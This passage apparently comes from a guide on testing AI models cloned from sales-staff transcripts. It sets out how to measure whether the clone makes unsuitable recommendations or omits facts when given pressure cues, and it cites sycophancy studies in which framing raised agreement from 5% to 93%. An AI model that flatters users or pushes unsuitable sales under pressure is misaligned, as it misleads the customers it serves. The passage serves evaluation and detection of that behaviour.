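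These methods replace the staff's judgement with that of whoever writes the standard. If the standard doesn't mention cheaper alternatives, replies that omit them get the same reward as before, and the habit continues. If the sales department writes it, a rule such as "always present the benefits of upgrading" could bring back the distortion even if the transcripts don't contain it. Someone with no stake in sales should write the standard, and the company should test it on cases where independent advisers already agree on the right answer.

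### Testing the clone under pressure

Whichever remedy it chooses, a company can test whether its clone still responds to the pressures its staff were under. As in the month-end check suggested earlier, the tester keeps the simulated customers and their needs the same and changes only a cue of pressure. One version says that it is the last day of the month, another that the team is two sales short of its target, and another that 14 callers are waiting. A neutral version has none of these cues. For each cue $k$, the effect is

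$$\Delta_k = r_k - r_{\text{neutral}},$$

where $r$ is the rate of some fault. *SyPS* (2026) measures sycophancy in the same way, by subtracting a model's score on a neutral prompt from its score on prompts that ask for reassurance or express distress. Framing alone can have a very large effect. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with users on sycophantic topics 93% of the time when the prompt cast it as a casual friend, but only 5% of the time with a neutral prompt. A test that used only the neutral prompt would have missed nearly all of this.

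The tester should measure at least three faults separately: unsuitable recommendations, important facts left out, and conversations that end before the customer's problem is solved. A target might mainly affect the recommendations, while a long queue might mainly affect the other two. A good agent may also speak more briefly when others are waiting, so shorter replies shouldn't count as a fault in themselves. The right advice should be the same in every version, so the customers shouldn't ask about an offer that really ends that day.

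A test needs about 430 conversations per version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unsuitable recommendations from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. Some versions should be controls. One can include an irrelevant line, such as a remark about the weather, to measure how much the answers change when the prompt changes at all. Another can include "There is no sales target this month" to check whether merely mentioning a target has an effect. The wording should resemble the staff's own records, because behaviour that depends on a cue may not appear if the test phrases the cue differently.

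Running the same tests on the model before cloning shows how much of the effect came from the staff. Suppose the original model's rate of unsuitable recommendations rises from 2% to 3% when the team is two sales short, while the clone's rises from 6% to 14%. Cloning then accounts for seven points of the clone's eight-point rise. But a clone that makes unsuitable recommendations 14% of the time in every version would show no effect of pressure, so the rate in the neutral version matters as much as the differences between versions.

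If the company uses pay labels, it should run the test with the flat-pay label in place. If the clone still pushes harder when the team is two sales short, the label hasn't overridden what the clone learned about targets, and the company should keep information about how close the team is to its target out of the prompts until it has retrained the clone.
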